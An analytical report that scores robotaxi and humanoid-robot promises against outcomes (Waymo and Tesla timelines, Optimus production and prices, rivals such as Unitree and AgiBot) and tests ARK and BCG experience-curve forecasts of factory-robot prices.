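Targets for the number of cities are easier to meet than targets for the number of cars, since a company can open a city with a few dozen vehicles in a small area. Tesla's service covers 690 square miles in Austin but 26 in Orlando and 24 in Tampa. Waymo's filings show its reported area in California growing from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298 in one quarter. The public version of the filings leaves out trips per tract, and Hubbard calls the larger area a statement of intent.

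DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that Waymo's latest target is to grow from about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 to 20,000 by the end of 2027, using some of the $5 billion it had just borrowed. Stumpf noted in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the figures came from people familiar with the plans, so the target is not a public promise. Stumpf adds that Hyundai says it will build "tens of thousands" of robotaxis for Waymo.

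Waymo's fleet doubled from 2,000 to 4,000 in the 14 months from August 2025 to October 2026. Reaching 20,000 requires another 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5). At the recent pace, that would take about 32 months, until mid-2029, for a slip ratio of 2.3. To finish on time, Waymo would have to double its fleet every six months. It now has money and suppliers, but it also had suppliers in 2018. More cars won't help if the limit is construction zones or demand, and the empty miles in California are some evidence that it is demand.

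### What the industry expected

Executives may have reasons to name early dates in public, so industry surveys offer a useful comparison. The consultancy McKinsey asked industry decision-makers in 2021 and 2023 when they expected each level of vehicle automation to arrive. Between the two surveys, the expected dates moved back by two to three years on average, according to results published in January 2024. In the 2023 survey, respondents expected robotaxis at large scale around 2030 and driverless trucks between 2028 and 2031.

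The surveys were about two years apart, and the expected dates moved later by at least that much. Respondents to the second survey therefore expected to wait as long for large-scale robotaxis as respondents had in 2021, or slightly longer. Musk's forecasts moved in the same way, but from a much earlier starting point. A forecaster who assumed that the industry's expected wait would stay constant would have predicted the second survey well.

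Waymo's growth since the second survey makes the 2030 date plausible, depending on what "large scale" means. Its 4,488 vehicles would have been a large fleet by 2021 standards, but they are about 5 percent of the number Waymo lined up in 2018.

### Does a car with remote helpers count?

So far, "driverless" has meant a car with no employee inside. Karpathy thinks this is somewhat deceptive. In his interview with Patel, he said that companies hadn't really removed the person: "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them." He also said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Dolgov says a car either needs a human driver behind the wheel or it doesn't, and "everything else is nuance."

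When a Waymo car can't work out what to do, such as which lane to take, it can stop and ask remote staff. They can pick a lane or draw a path for it, and the car then drives itself. Hubbard found 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four per 100 rides. Nearly half of the miles are driven without passengers, so many of these stops probably happen in empty cars. At 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles and an average ride of 4.25 miles, about one ride in 50 includes a stop, if stops are equally common with and without passengers. The count covers only stops, so it may leave out help that a car receives while moving.

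The rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so the cars did not become more independent over those six months. Waymo has also used remote staff to make up for weaknesses in its software. Its recall remedy in June combined better recognition of construction zones with changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters one on a freeway. Remote help doesn't always go well. SFist (2026) described a rider's videos from May, in which a remote operator took over the car before it drove through cones and swerved around trucks. Waymo responded that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day.

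The next table gives the slip ratio for four promises under three definitions of a kept promise.

| Promise | Employee in the car allowed | Nobody in the car, remote help allowed | No remote help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012 | 0.9 | 1.6 | at least 2.8 |
| Waymo, Jan 2018 | 0.9 | 2.9 | at least 9.6 |
| Musk, Apr 2019 | 3.6 | 4.0 | at least 4.5 |
| Musk, Jan 2025 | 0.9 | 2.4 | at least 4.4 |

The last column assumes that Tesla's robotaxis, like Waymo's, can call on remote staff. Tesla has advertised for remote operators.

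On the loosest definition, three of the four promises were kept on time. Waymo let selected members of the public ride with a safety driver in April 2017, within the five years Brin had promised, and launched its paid service in December 2018, also with safety drivers. On the strictest definition, nobody has kept any of the four, so a vendor and a critic can both cite the record accurately and reach opposite conclusions.

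The wording of the promises best fits the middle column. Waymo said "driverless" and Musk said "unsupervised", which rules out an employee in the car. Brin promised that ordinary people would be able to experience the cars, so the looser score is easiest to justify for him. Nobody promised to do without remote staff, though most people listening in 2012 or 2019 probably imagined a car that needed none.

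For forecasting jobs, the amount of human work that remains is a more useful measure. Waymo reports about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. At that rate, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 on duty. If Waymo had understated the number tenfold, that fleet would need about 4,700, or one for every four cars, compared with one driver per car for ordinary taxis.

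## Do robot numbers and prices arrive as promised? Humanoid robots, 2021 to 2026

Musk announced a humanoid robot in August 2021, while he was still forecasting fully self-driving Teslas by the end of that year. The robot did not exist yet, so a person in a skintight suit danced on stage (Fortune, 2024). Musk said a prototype would probably be ready the next year, and Tesla showed one in September 2022. He then predicted that the robot, Optimus, would probably cost less than $20,000 and that Tesla could take orders in three to five years.

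### Tesla's dates for Optimus

The table scores Musk's main dated promises about Optimus by the same rules as the self-driving promises, as of 5 December 2026.

| Made | Promise | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2021 | Prototype in 2022 | Sep 2022 | 0.8 |
| Apr 2022 | Production in 2023 | July 2026 | 2.5 |
| Apr 2024 | Robots working in Tesla factories by the end of 2024 | Between Jan and Sep 2026 | 2.6 to 3.5 |
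| Apr 2024 | Deliveries to other companies in 2025 | Unmet; Tesla now expects the end of 2027 | at least 1.5, or 2.2 on the new date |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies in 2026 | Tesla will miss it | at least 1.4 on the new date |
| Apr 2026 | Production at Fremont, California, from late July or August | July 2026 | 1.0 |

Whether Tesla has met its factory promise depends on what counts as work. *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Musk admitted no Optimus was doing truly useful work in Tesla's factories. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that by September some were working there, but only in supervised areas and on tasks programmed in advance. The table counts this as work, which is generous. If the promise meant robots that could work unsupervised,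 it is an open miss with a ratio of at least 3.8.

After the prototype, the only promise Tesla kept on time was one it made three months ahead, about a production line it was already converting. The robotaxi record has the same pattern. The date for deliveries to other companies also keeps moving back, as the dates in Musk's self-driving forecasts did. In April 2024 it was at most 20 months away, and in October 2026 it was still about 14 months away, so the wait had shrunk by about six months in 30 months. At that pace, the first outside customer would get a robot in 2032. The pace should improve now that Tesla has a production line, but the slow progress so far is a reason to doubt the current date.

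Tesla has kept the end of 2027 as a target for its Optimus robot since January 2026, but has changed what it plans to achieve by then. In January, Musk aimed to sell Optimus to consumers by that date, according to New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026). In April, the goal was for Optimus to be useful outside Tesla "sometime next year" (TechRepublic's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale*). By October, Tesla expected to deliver the first robots around the end of 2027 to companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

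Reports of Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026 differ on when Optimus will reach homes. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that it could do so in roughly a year, while 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that industry will come first and homes later, as output grows. Judging whether Tesla meets the 2027 date requires deciding in advance whether it applies to industrial customers or to homes.

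### Tesla's production numbers

Tesla has missed its production forecasts by much more than its dates. In January 2025 it planned internally to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year. Musk said Tesla would probably miss that but would make several thousand, and in March he hoped for 5,000 in 2025 and about 50,000 in 2026. The research firm Omdia estimated that Tesla shipped around 150 in 2025. Tesla had no outside customers for Optimus, so those robots presumably stayed within the company.

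Production in 2026 has been far higher. Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars at Fremont in May and gave the space to Optimus. Tesla was building a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August, according to The Information. Managers wanted a line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

At those rates, Tesla would build roughly 6,600 robots (at 300 a week) to 22,000 (at 1,000 a week) in the 22 weeks from the start of August to the end of December 2026, plus a few hundred from the spring. Even the higher figure, which assumes Tesla reached its year-end goal in August, is less than half of the 50,000 Musk forecast. Basenor's *Tesla Optimus Pilot Production Line Gets First Look on Video* gives Tesla's 2026 target as 50,000 to 100,000, but Basenor sells Tesla accessories and no other source confirms the upper figure.

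Tesla announced in October that it had started production on its high-volume line, designed for a million robots a year. It had already described Optimus as in production at Fremont in July, as PYMNTS reported in *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026). On the October call, Musk said that most of the line was installed but that reaching the full rate of about 20,000 robots a week would take at least a year because parts of the design were still changing.

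If Tesla made 400 robots a week in August 2026, it would have to double its output 5.6 times to reach 20,000 a week. To do that by October 2027, it would have to double output every two and a half months. At the six-month doubling time that Epoch AI measured for the whole industry, Tesla would reach 20,000 in mid-2029. Tesla's output grew roughly tenfold between the spring and August, but going from 40 robots a week to 400 is much easier than going from 2,000 to 20,000.

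Tesla's first large batches of robots will go to training rather than to customers. Tesla can't collect data from robots in daily use the way it does from its cars, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practice tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. At 400 a week, that would take 25 to 50 weeks of production. Musk could therefore announce 20,000 robots in 2027 even if none of them does work that people were previously paid to do.

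Tesla's financial reports don't help check any of this. The third-quarter report gave no output, orders or revenue for Optimus and left its capacity blank, as 易 (2026) noted in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. At the December meeting, Musk repeated the target of production at scale in late 2027 but gave no number of robots (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*), so almost any output could count as meeting it.

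According to 胡 (2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*), the October report described the robots as Tesla's first of production quality and the process as good enough for a commercial product. But The Information reported that the version now coming off the line is not the one Tesla plans to sell, which still has to pass stricter durability tests. Both reports can be true if the process is ready but the design isn't.

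Musk has become more cautious about the near term. Asked on an earnings call when Optimus production would start, he said he had to "inject some reality into the situation" (Wayt, *Elon Musk Strikes Unusually Cautious Tone on Tesla Call*). In April he warned that early output would be "quite slow" and again postponed the presentation of the third-generation robot (UNN, *Tesla again postponed the presentation of the Optimus V3 robot*). In December he said that producing the robot at scale was 10 to 100 times harder than designing the prototype (克雷西, 2026, *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台*). This caution may make his next forecasts more accurate, but he is still optimistic about the long term. At the same meeting, he predicted that Optimus would eventually bring in about 80 percent of Tesla's revenue.

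### Other makers' production numbers

Some of Tesla's rivals have met their production targets.

| Who and when | Promised | Actual | Promised ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Mar 2025 | 5,000 in 2025 | about 150 | about 33 |
| Tesla, Mar 2025 | About 50,000 in 2026 | roughly 7,000 to 22,000 | 2 to 7 |
| AgiBot, early 2025 | Up to 5,000 in 2025 | more than 5,100 | 1.0 |
| UBTech, Nov 2025 | 500 deliveries by the end of 2025 | about 1,000 | 0.5 |
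| Agility, 2023 | A factory able to grow past 10,000 a year, no date | 150 to 500 a year | 20 to 67 |

AgiBot and Tesla had the same target for 2025. AgiBot met it by its own count, and Omdia's estimate was also above 5,000. UBTech's target was easy because the company announced it with less than two months of the year left. It had also taken orders worth about 1.3 billion yuan ($180 million) for its Walker humanoids in 2025, many of them from centers where robots record training data. UBTech's orders, output and deliveries all grew together, which happens less often than one might expect.

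The Chinese companies succeeded partly because of what they promised. Robots for university labs, stage shows and data-collection centers need only the abilities they already have, so the maker's problem is building enough of them. Tesla wants Optimus to do factory work, and it can't sell the robot for that until it works. Counting humanoids misses the difference between AgiBot's promise to deliver robots and Tesla's promise to deliver robots that can do factory work.

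Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, forecast in February 2026 that the company would ship 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids that year. One count put the world total above 38,000 at the end of September. If Unitree kept its 2025 share of more than a quarter, it would have passed 10,000 by then.

American companies other than Tesla have made large promises with distant dates. The founder of Figure, a California company, said in early 2025 that it could ship 100,000 robots over the next four years, and in March it announced a factory with an initial capacity of 12,000 a year. Omdia estimated that Figure shipped about 150 in 2025. To reach a total of 100,000 by the end of 2028, Figure would have to increase its shipments more than eightfold every year.

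Figure's robots spent eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where by the company's own account they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. That is about 72 parts an hour, a respectable pace for the one task they did. But their total hours were fewer than the roughly 2,000 a full-time employee works in a year. The company retired them in late 2025 and moved on to a new model.

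In March 2025, 1X planned to test its home robot, NEO, in at least a few hundred homes by the end of the year. In October it began taking orders instead, with the first deliveries due in 2026. Buyers can ask a 1X employee to operate the robot remotely for chores it hasn't learned. The investment firm EQT has also agreed to make up to 10,000 NEOs available between 2026 and 2030 to the companies it owns. That commitment is as loose as GXO's plan for up to 1,000 Apollos.

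Agility gave no date for reaching 10,000 robots a year, so it hasn't missed that target. But it expected capacity for hundreds in the factory's first year, and more than two years after the announcement, Epoch AI's estimate was still in the hundreds.

### How many humanoids there are

Estimates of how many humanoid robots makers built in 2025 range from 16,000 (Denain and Rivière) to more than 20,000 (Interact Analysis), so even past production is uncertain by at least a quarter. Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech together made about 12,600, or nearly 80 percent of the lower estimate, and Unitree alone made about 6,500.

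The six-month doubling that Denain and Rivière found has roughly continued in 2026. Epoch counted about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and doubling every six months would bring the total to about 64,000 in 2026. Shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter alone. If they keep growing at the trend rate in the fourth quarter, to about 22,600, the year's total will be near 61,000. The counts come from different organizations with different definitions, so the match may be partly luck, but total production has not fallen behind the trend.

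Vendors can fairly cite this as evidence that the industry as a whole delivers volume. Whether that volume lasts depends on the buyers, who mostly want humanoids for research or marketing. A lab needs only a few robots, and a shopping mall that hires a dancing robot for its opening may not hire one next year. But Denain and Rivière note that makers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines, because demand hasn't required them, so there is room to grow if the robots become useful.

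They trust the trend for four-legged robots more. Makers built about 81,000 in 2025, up from a few thousand a year, and output doubled every ten months. Customers use them for practical work in inspection, security and surveillance. These robots get much less attention than humanoids, and few vendors made grand promises about them.

### Hands, gears and chips

In October, Tesla listed the robot's AI, electromechanical design and reliability as unsolved problems. Reliability includes making sure that the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. Musk expects Tesla to solve these problems and deliver robots around the end of 2027, which leaves no time between finishing the design and shipping it.

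The hand is the main hardware problem. Musk said that fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear, and a robot's skin doesn't heal. A Tesla engineer added that the hand's custom gears still weren't reliable enough. The Information had already reported fragile hands, misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that couldn't maintain quality at volume. On another Tesla call, according to AllMind's transcript, Musk promised that Optimus would have "human and then superhuman dexterity" but gave no date.

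The AI is no further along. Tesla said in July that Optimus would be the first humanoid to learn work without programming. In September, the robots in its factories were still running tasks engineers had programmed. In October, Musk said Tesla was still working on problems with the AI's architecture, and promised that within a month or two there would be a video of Optimus doing things nobody had programmed.

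Precision reducers, the gears at a robot's joints, could also run short. Denain and Rivière calculated a limit of about 500,000 humanoids a year based on two of the three types of reducer, assuming that no other industry buys them.

| Type of reducer | Where a humanoid uses it | World output a year | Needed per robot | Robots a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
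| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

If Optimus used the first two types in these numbers, Tesla's planned output of a million robots a year would require twice the world's current supply of them.

Estimates of how many strain wave gears the world makes differ about fivefold. A million Optimus robots would need about 14 million of them, roughly six times world output, according to *马斯克重磅表态：特斯拉80%收入将来自机器人* (肖, 2026). That implies the world makes about 2.3 million a year, enough for 167,000 robots. Epoch's estimate of 12 million would be enough for about 860,000. Perhaps the lower count includes only the most precise gears. Tesla also benefits if investors believe the gears are scarce, because it says it is inventing its own way to make them, while rivals would have to buy theirs.

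Dexterous hands could make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière say that Optimus has about 50 actuators (motors with their gearing) in each hand, and that demand for reducers could triple or more if other makers copied it. Basenor gives 50 in total for both hands and forearms, which would halve the extra demand. Makers can avoid much of that demand by choosing a simpler hand. Warehouse and light manufacturing jobs don't need full dexterity, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

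None of these limits is permanent. Makers of reducers work to tolerances of micrometers and don't need the clean rooms that chip factories do, so supply can grow as companies build more plants. But a forecast with a date is hard to meet because every part has to be ready at once. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk says the slowest one sets the pace. If each part independently had a 99.99 percent chance of arriving on time and in good condition, the chance that all of them would is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent.

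Musk has also said that Tesla wouldn't have enough AI chips to scale up Optimus without Terafab, a chip factory it plans in Texas. Tesla expects Terafab to reach volume production in late 2028, a year after the target date for Optimus at scale. If Musk is right about the chips, "at scale" in 2027 must mean far fewer than a million robots a year.

### What happened to prices

Musk's forecast price for Optimus has risen before Tesla has sold any of the robots. In 2022 he said it would probably be under $20,000. In October 2024 he said $20,000 to $30,000, and later about $30,000 if production passed a million a year. Inflation accounts for only a small part of the increase. At the December 2026 meeting, Tesla said the robot's manufacturing cost was approaching the expected cost of the Cybercab, which it sells for $29,990. A cost below $30,000 is therefore plausible at high volume, but Tesla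 has not announced a price or opened orders.

Unitree's prices have fallen. It launched a full-size humanoid, the H1, at about $90,000 in 2023, the smaller G1 at $16,000 in 2024 and the R1 at $5,900 in 2025. According to its listing prospectus, the average selling price of its humanoids fell 72 percent, from about 593,000 yuan ($84,000) in 2023, when it sold only a handful, to about 168,000 yuan ($24,000) in the first nine months of 2025.

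Much of the fall in the average price came from selling a smaller robot. The H1 is as tall as an adult, while the G1 is about 1.3 meters tall and weighs 35 kilograms. The average price is also a poor guide to what a robot costs to make. Unitree's overall gross margin was close to 60 percent in 2025, so a $24,000 robot would have cost roughly $10,000 to build if humanoids earned the same margin. At that cost, Unitree could cut prices a long way without making a loss, and a rival selling at cost would have to build its robots for about $10,000 to match it.

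In early 2024, Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that the cost of making a humanoid had fallen 40 percent in a year, from between $50,000 and $250,000 to between $30,000 and $150,000. They had expected a decline of 15 to 20 percent a year. They credited cheaper components, a wider choice of suppliers and better design.

Hardly anyone was selling humanoids in 2023, so Goldman's estimate rests on what parts should cost, though it is often repeated as if it described a market. The range is also too wide to tell a buyer much. A few months later Unitree put the G1 on sale for $16,000, about half of Goldman's lowest figure for the cost of making a humanoid. The G1 is smaller than the robots Goldman probably had in mind. Still, the bank was too cautious, as the solar forecasters had been, even though it had good reason to be optimistic about a new market.

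Four-legged robots have been cheap for longer than humanoids. Unitree's entry-level model cost $2,700 in 2021 and its successor $1,600 in 2023, and Denain and Rivière still gave a price of about $1,600 in April 2026. Output doubled more than three times in the 33 months to April 2026, so at a learning rate of 20 percent the price should have dropped to about $770. Unitree's costs may have fallen without a price cut if it kept the savings as profit or put them into better sensors. A company without a serious competitor at that price has little reason to cut it.

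A rough estimate puts the average price of Unitree's robot dogs in 2025 at about 24,000 yuan ($3,400), twice the entry price. Denain and Rivière put Unitree's share of the four-legged market at about 40 percent, or 32,000 robots that year. If the 5,500 humanoids it delivered brought in 168,000 yuan each, they account for about 920 million of the company's 1.70 billion yuan in revenue. The estimate divides the rest among the 32,000 dogs, so it would be lower if Unitree also sold other products.

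### Are price promises kept more often?

Few forecasts of future robot prices have come due, so this comparison uses Tesla's other vehicles. In October 2024 Musk said the Cybercab would cost less than $30,000 and go on sale before 2027. Tesla opened invitation-only orders in November 2026 at $29,990, which met the price promise, and planned to sell "a few" in December. Tesla announced the Cybertruck in 2019 at $39,900, but the cheapest version listed in 2023 was $60,990, 53 percent more. Goldman forecast that humanoid costs would fall, and they turned out lower than it predicted.

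Vendors have done worse on promises of useful work. Tesla did not have robots working in its factories by the end of 2024, or genuinely useful ones in 2025, and 1X had not made its first customer deliveries by the end of 2025. UBTech's target is not due until 2027, when it wants its robots to be 80 percent as productive as people, up from half at best in January 2026.

Two of the three price forecasts came out as well as promised or better, and none of the three forecasts of useful work came true on time. Six cases are weak evidence, but there is good reason to expect the difference, because a company sets its own prices. It can accept a loss, leave out expensive features or wait until it can afford the price it named. Useful work depends on things a company can't simply decide, such as whether a robot's hand will last a year.

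Tesla met its promised price for the Cybercab while the software that would let an owner free a stuck car was still unfinished, and Tesla staff were moving stuck cars remotely. 1X likewise set a firm price of $20,000 for NEO before the robot could do most chores without help.

That freedom also makes a kept price promise less informative. The basic G1 comes without dexterous hands, the part that Tesla finds hardest to make, and buyers who want hands or the ability to program the robot pay much more for another version. Partly for that reason, and partly because Unitree still sold some full-size machines, its average selling price was about $24,000, roughly 50% above the G1's launch price. A forecaster who reads that humanoids now cost $16,000 or $5,900 should ask whether the robot at that price could do the job.

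## Did experience-curve forecasts of factory robot prices come true?

Humanoids are too new to test a price forecast, but companies have sold robotic arms to factories since the 1960s, and two well-known forecasts of the arms' price were for 2025. ARK Invest, the fund manager whose learning rate for robots Forethought borrowed, based its forecast on Wright's law. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) expected prices to fall more slowly.

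### What ARK and BCG forecast

*Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (Korus, 2017, updated January 2019) presents ARK's estimate that the cost of a factory robot had fallen by about 50 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. ARK concluded that the average robot would cost less than $11,000 by 2025. It expected new industries to then start buying robots, raising yearly sales from about 380,000 in 2017 to 3.4 million in 2025.

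In 2015, BCG projected that robot hardware and software prices would fall by more than 20 percent over a decade. According to ARK, BCG's figure for 2025 was roughly $24,000, which ARK called "far too conservative". BCG thought material costs would slow the decline, but ARK thought 3D printing could cut the materials in a robot by up to 75 percent. BCG also forecast that shipments would rise from around 200,000 in 2014 to more than 500,000 in 2025, or more than 700,000 in an aggressive scenario, according to *Robots will perform 25% of industrial work by 2025* (2015).

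### What a factory robot cost in 2025

The IFR counted 603,000 new factory robots in 2025, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026). Interact Analysis' *Annual industrial robot shipments ‘will reach more than 760k units in 2030’* (2026) gives a lower count of 549,555.

The price is harder to establish. In January 2026, IFR's *Press Releases* page put the market value of installations at $16.7 billion. IFR's latest annual data then covered 2024, when factories installed 542,076 robots (Müller, 2025, *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots*). That gives an average of about $30,800 per robot. A year earlier, IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2025* put the value at $16.5 billion, or about $30,500 for each robot installed in 2023.

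These averages are an uncertain guide to prices because dividing the world value by the number of robots mostly recovers the IFR's own price estimate. Müller (2025) explains in *World Robotics 2025* that the IFR calculates average prices for China, the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea, then estimates the world value from them. The IFR's definition of a robot also leaves out the gripper or tool on the end of the arm.

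Interact Analysis, which keeps a separate series, reported that makers' average revenue per robot fell from around $31,100 in 2018 to $25,600 in 2024 (Mou, 2025, *Global Industrial Robot Shipments Declined in 2024, Recovery Expected in 2025*). It fell 3.6 percent in 2024 alone, when the IFR's average rose by about 1 percent. Mou expected it to fall 1 to 2 percent a year after that, which would put 2025 at about $25,200.

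| Quantity in 2025 | ARK | BCG | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | under $11,000 | about $24,000 | $25,000 to $31,000 |
| Robots sold | 3.4 million | 500,000 to 700,000 | 550,000 to 603,000 |
| Price × robots sold | $37 billion | $12 to $17 billion | $14 to $19 billion |
| Robots in use | no figure | 4 million | 5 million |

ARK's price forecast was too low by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8, and its sales forecast was about six times too high. BCG's price forecast was 5 to 22 percent too low, and actual sales fell within its forecast range. BCG's forecast of robots in use looks a million too low compared with the IFR's count, but that count assumes that every robot outside Japan works for 12 years. Müller says that cheap robots may last less than five years, so the true number could be closer to BCG's.

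Like ARK, the market-research firm ABI Research was too optimistic. The World Economic Forum's *Sales of industrial robots are surging* (2017) cites ABI's forecast that shipments could be worth $45 billion in 2025, more than twice the outcome.

BCG's best-known price forecast can't be checked, because there doesn't seem to be a comparable figure for 2025 and accounts differ on what the forecast covered. BCG predicted that a robotic spot welder, which had cost $182,000 in 2005 and $133,000 in 2014, would cost $103,000 by 2025. BCG's text, as quoted in The Robot Report's *Forecast* (2015), describes this as the total cost of "owning and operating" the welder, which would include years of electricity and repairs. Drives & Controls describes it as the average cost of an installation in the United States.

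### Too few robots and too steep a curve

ARK could have been wrong about how many robots makers would build, how much each doubling would cut the cost, or both. Telling these errors apart requires a starting price and a starting total of robots built. Inbolt's *Industrial robot cost decline*, a blog post by a robotics company, gives what appear to be ARK's updated figures of $46,000 in 2010, $27,000 in 2017 and a projected $10,856 in 2025. Makers had built roughly 3.8 million factory robots by the end of 2017. Müller's regional figures add about 3.3 million from 2018 to 2024, and the 603,000 from 2025 bring the total to about 7.7 million.

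So cumulative production doubled only once in eight years. If sales had instead grown steadily from 380,000 to 3.4 million, makers would have built another 12.6 million robots, for a total of 16.4 million.

Robots' actual learning rate was also lower than ARK's. EY cites a later ARK price estimate of about $23,000 for 2022, which is 15 percent below the 2017 price. Over the same period, the total number of robots built rose from 3.8 million to about 6.0 million, or log₂(6.0 ÷ 3.8) = 0.66 doublings. The learning rate was therefore 1 − 0.85^(1 ÷ 0.66), or about 21 percent.

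| Learning rate | Robots built by the end of 2025 | Doublings since 2017 | Price in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (ARK's) | 16.4 million (ARK's sales) | 2.1 | $6,300 |
| 50% (ARK's) | 7.7 million (actual) | 1.0 | $13,300 |
| 21% (achieved) | 7.7 million (actual) | 1.0 | $21,200 |

The last price is below the $25,000 to $31,000 range above because ARK's series starts lower than the others. Raising or lowering the 2017 total by half a million changes the middle price by less than $1,000.

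Replacing ARK's sales with the actual number raises the price by $7,000, and correcting the learning rate raises it by another $7,900, so the two errors had about the same effect. The table also shows that ARK's forecasts contradict each other. A 50 percent learning rate and 3.4 million sales should have given a price of about $6,300, not $10,856. Reaching the published price would take only 1.3 doublings, or 5.7 million more robots instead of 12.6 million.

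A likely explanation is the order of ARK's calculation. Korus says the sales forecast came from the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much sales grow when the price falls. ARK seems to have projected a price from modest production growth, used that price to project a boom in sales, and never recalculated the price to reflect the boom. Measured from the published price, the shortfall in robots accounts for only $2,400 of the error, and the learning rate for $7,900.

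Sales fell short of ARK's forecast partly because prices did not fall as far as it predicted. Between 2018 and 2025, robot prices fell by about 19 percent, according to Interact Analysis, and installations rose by about 45 percent. If the lower price caused all of that growth, each 1 percent cut in price raised sales by about 1.8 percent. At that rate, ARK's forecast price would have led to sales of about 1.9 million robots in 2025, which is three times what makers sold but still far short of the 3.4 million forecast.

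Wright's law would have produced a good forecast with ordinary inputs. The first version of ARK's forecast started from $31,000 in 2015, according to Visual Capitalist. Cumulative production then doubled about 1.3 times by 2025, so the standard 20 percent learning rate gives $31,000 × 0.8^1.3, or about $23,200. That is close to BCG's forecast, although it assumes the forecaster also predicted the volume correctly.

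Some sources still use ARK's steep rate of cost decline, although its forecast no longer holds. EY's article, which quotes a price for 2022, repeats ARK's prediction of a further 50 to 60 percent fall by 2025. Forethought's figure of one doubling to halve a robot's cost also comes from ARK, but if costs fall 21 to 23 percent per doubling, halving them takes about three doublings.

### Fitting the curve to a lucky period

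ARK's 50 percent learning rate was a fair reading of its own data. From 2010 to 2017, the average robot price in that data fell from $46,000 to $27,000, while the number of robots ever made grew from about 2.1 million to 3.8 million. That gives a learning rate of 46 percent, but it rests on less than one doubling of production. The estimate also varies a great deal with the period and price series used.

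| Price series | Period | Doublings | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARK | 2010–2017 | 0.9 | 46% |
| ARK | 2017–2022 | 0.7 | 21% |
| Interact Analysis | 2018–2024 | 0.8 | 23% |
| North American orders | 2014–early 2026 | 1.5 | −1% |

The North American row comes from two sets of trade figures. Makers shipped 25,425 robots worth $1.5 billion to North American customers in 2014, or about $59,000 each, according to The Robot Report. I-Connect007 reports orders for 9,055 robots worth $543 million in the first quarter of 2026, or about $60,000 each.

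According to the formula Lafond and colleagues derived for forecast errors, an eight-year forecast based on seven years of data is typically off by a factor of about 1.9 if prices are as noisy as solar prices. ARK's curve gives $13,300 at the actual volume, so a fair forecast would have been a range from $7,000 to $25,000. The actual price on ARK's scale, $21,200, falls inside that range. Robot prices are probably less noisy than solar prices, though. At half the noise, the factor would be about 1.4, and the actual price would fall outside the narrower range.

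The size of the forecast error depends partly on how inflation is treated. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2018 and 2024. Adjusting Interact Analysis' series for this raises the learning rate from 23 to 43 percent, not far from ARK's. If ARK meant its forecast in 2017 dollars, the comparable price was about $16,100 and the error was much smaller.

Exchange rates work in the opposite direction. Japanese companies earned 47 percent of the world's robot revenue in 2024, according to Mou, and the yen had lost about 27 percent of its dollar value since 2018. If those companies had kept their yen prices unchanged, the average dollar price would have fallen by roughly 13 percent, most of the 18 percent drop that Interact Analysis recorded. The true effect is probably smaller, because they also make robots abroad and set prices in local currencies, but the weak yen still explains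 some of the price decline that looks like learning.

### Averages that move when no robot gets cheaper

An average price also changes when customers buy different robots. The North American average fell from about $64,000 to $60,000 in the year to early 2026, while the number of robots ordered hardly changed. I-Connect007 attributes the drop in revenue mainly to carmakers, whose orders fell 35 percent in units and 48 percent in value. Carmakers buy expensive robots, so the average falls when they buy fewer.

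The same effect may have exaggerated the price decline in ARK's curve. North American buyers paid nearly twice the world average, and between 2015 and 2017 the Americas' share of installations fell from 15 to 12 percent as Asian factories bought more. That shift would have lowered the average price by about 4 percent even if no prices had changed, compared with the 13 percent fall in ARK's average over those two years.

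Comparing single products can mislead even more. When researchers at UC Berkeley said they could produce a two-armed robot for $5,000, ARK Invest compared it with Baxter, which Brooks's company Rethink Robotics had sold for $25,000 since 2012. ARK calculated that costs were falling 20 percent a year and wrote that it might need to be "more aggressive". But Baxter was on sale, while the Berkeley robot was a research project that nobody had yet manufactured at scale. Its $5,000 price was itself a forecast, so it couldn't confirm another one.

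### Prices that fall for other reasons

Falling prices can cause production to grow, rather than the other way around, because cheaper robots sell better. Suppose robots get 5 percent cheaper every year because electronics do, and the lower price makes cumulative production grow by 10 percent a year. Cumulative production then doubles every 7.3 years, and the price falls by 31 percent with each doubling. A forecaster who fits an experience curve will find a learning rate of 31 percent, even though building more robots did not reduce the cost.

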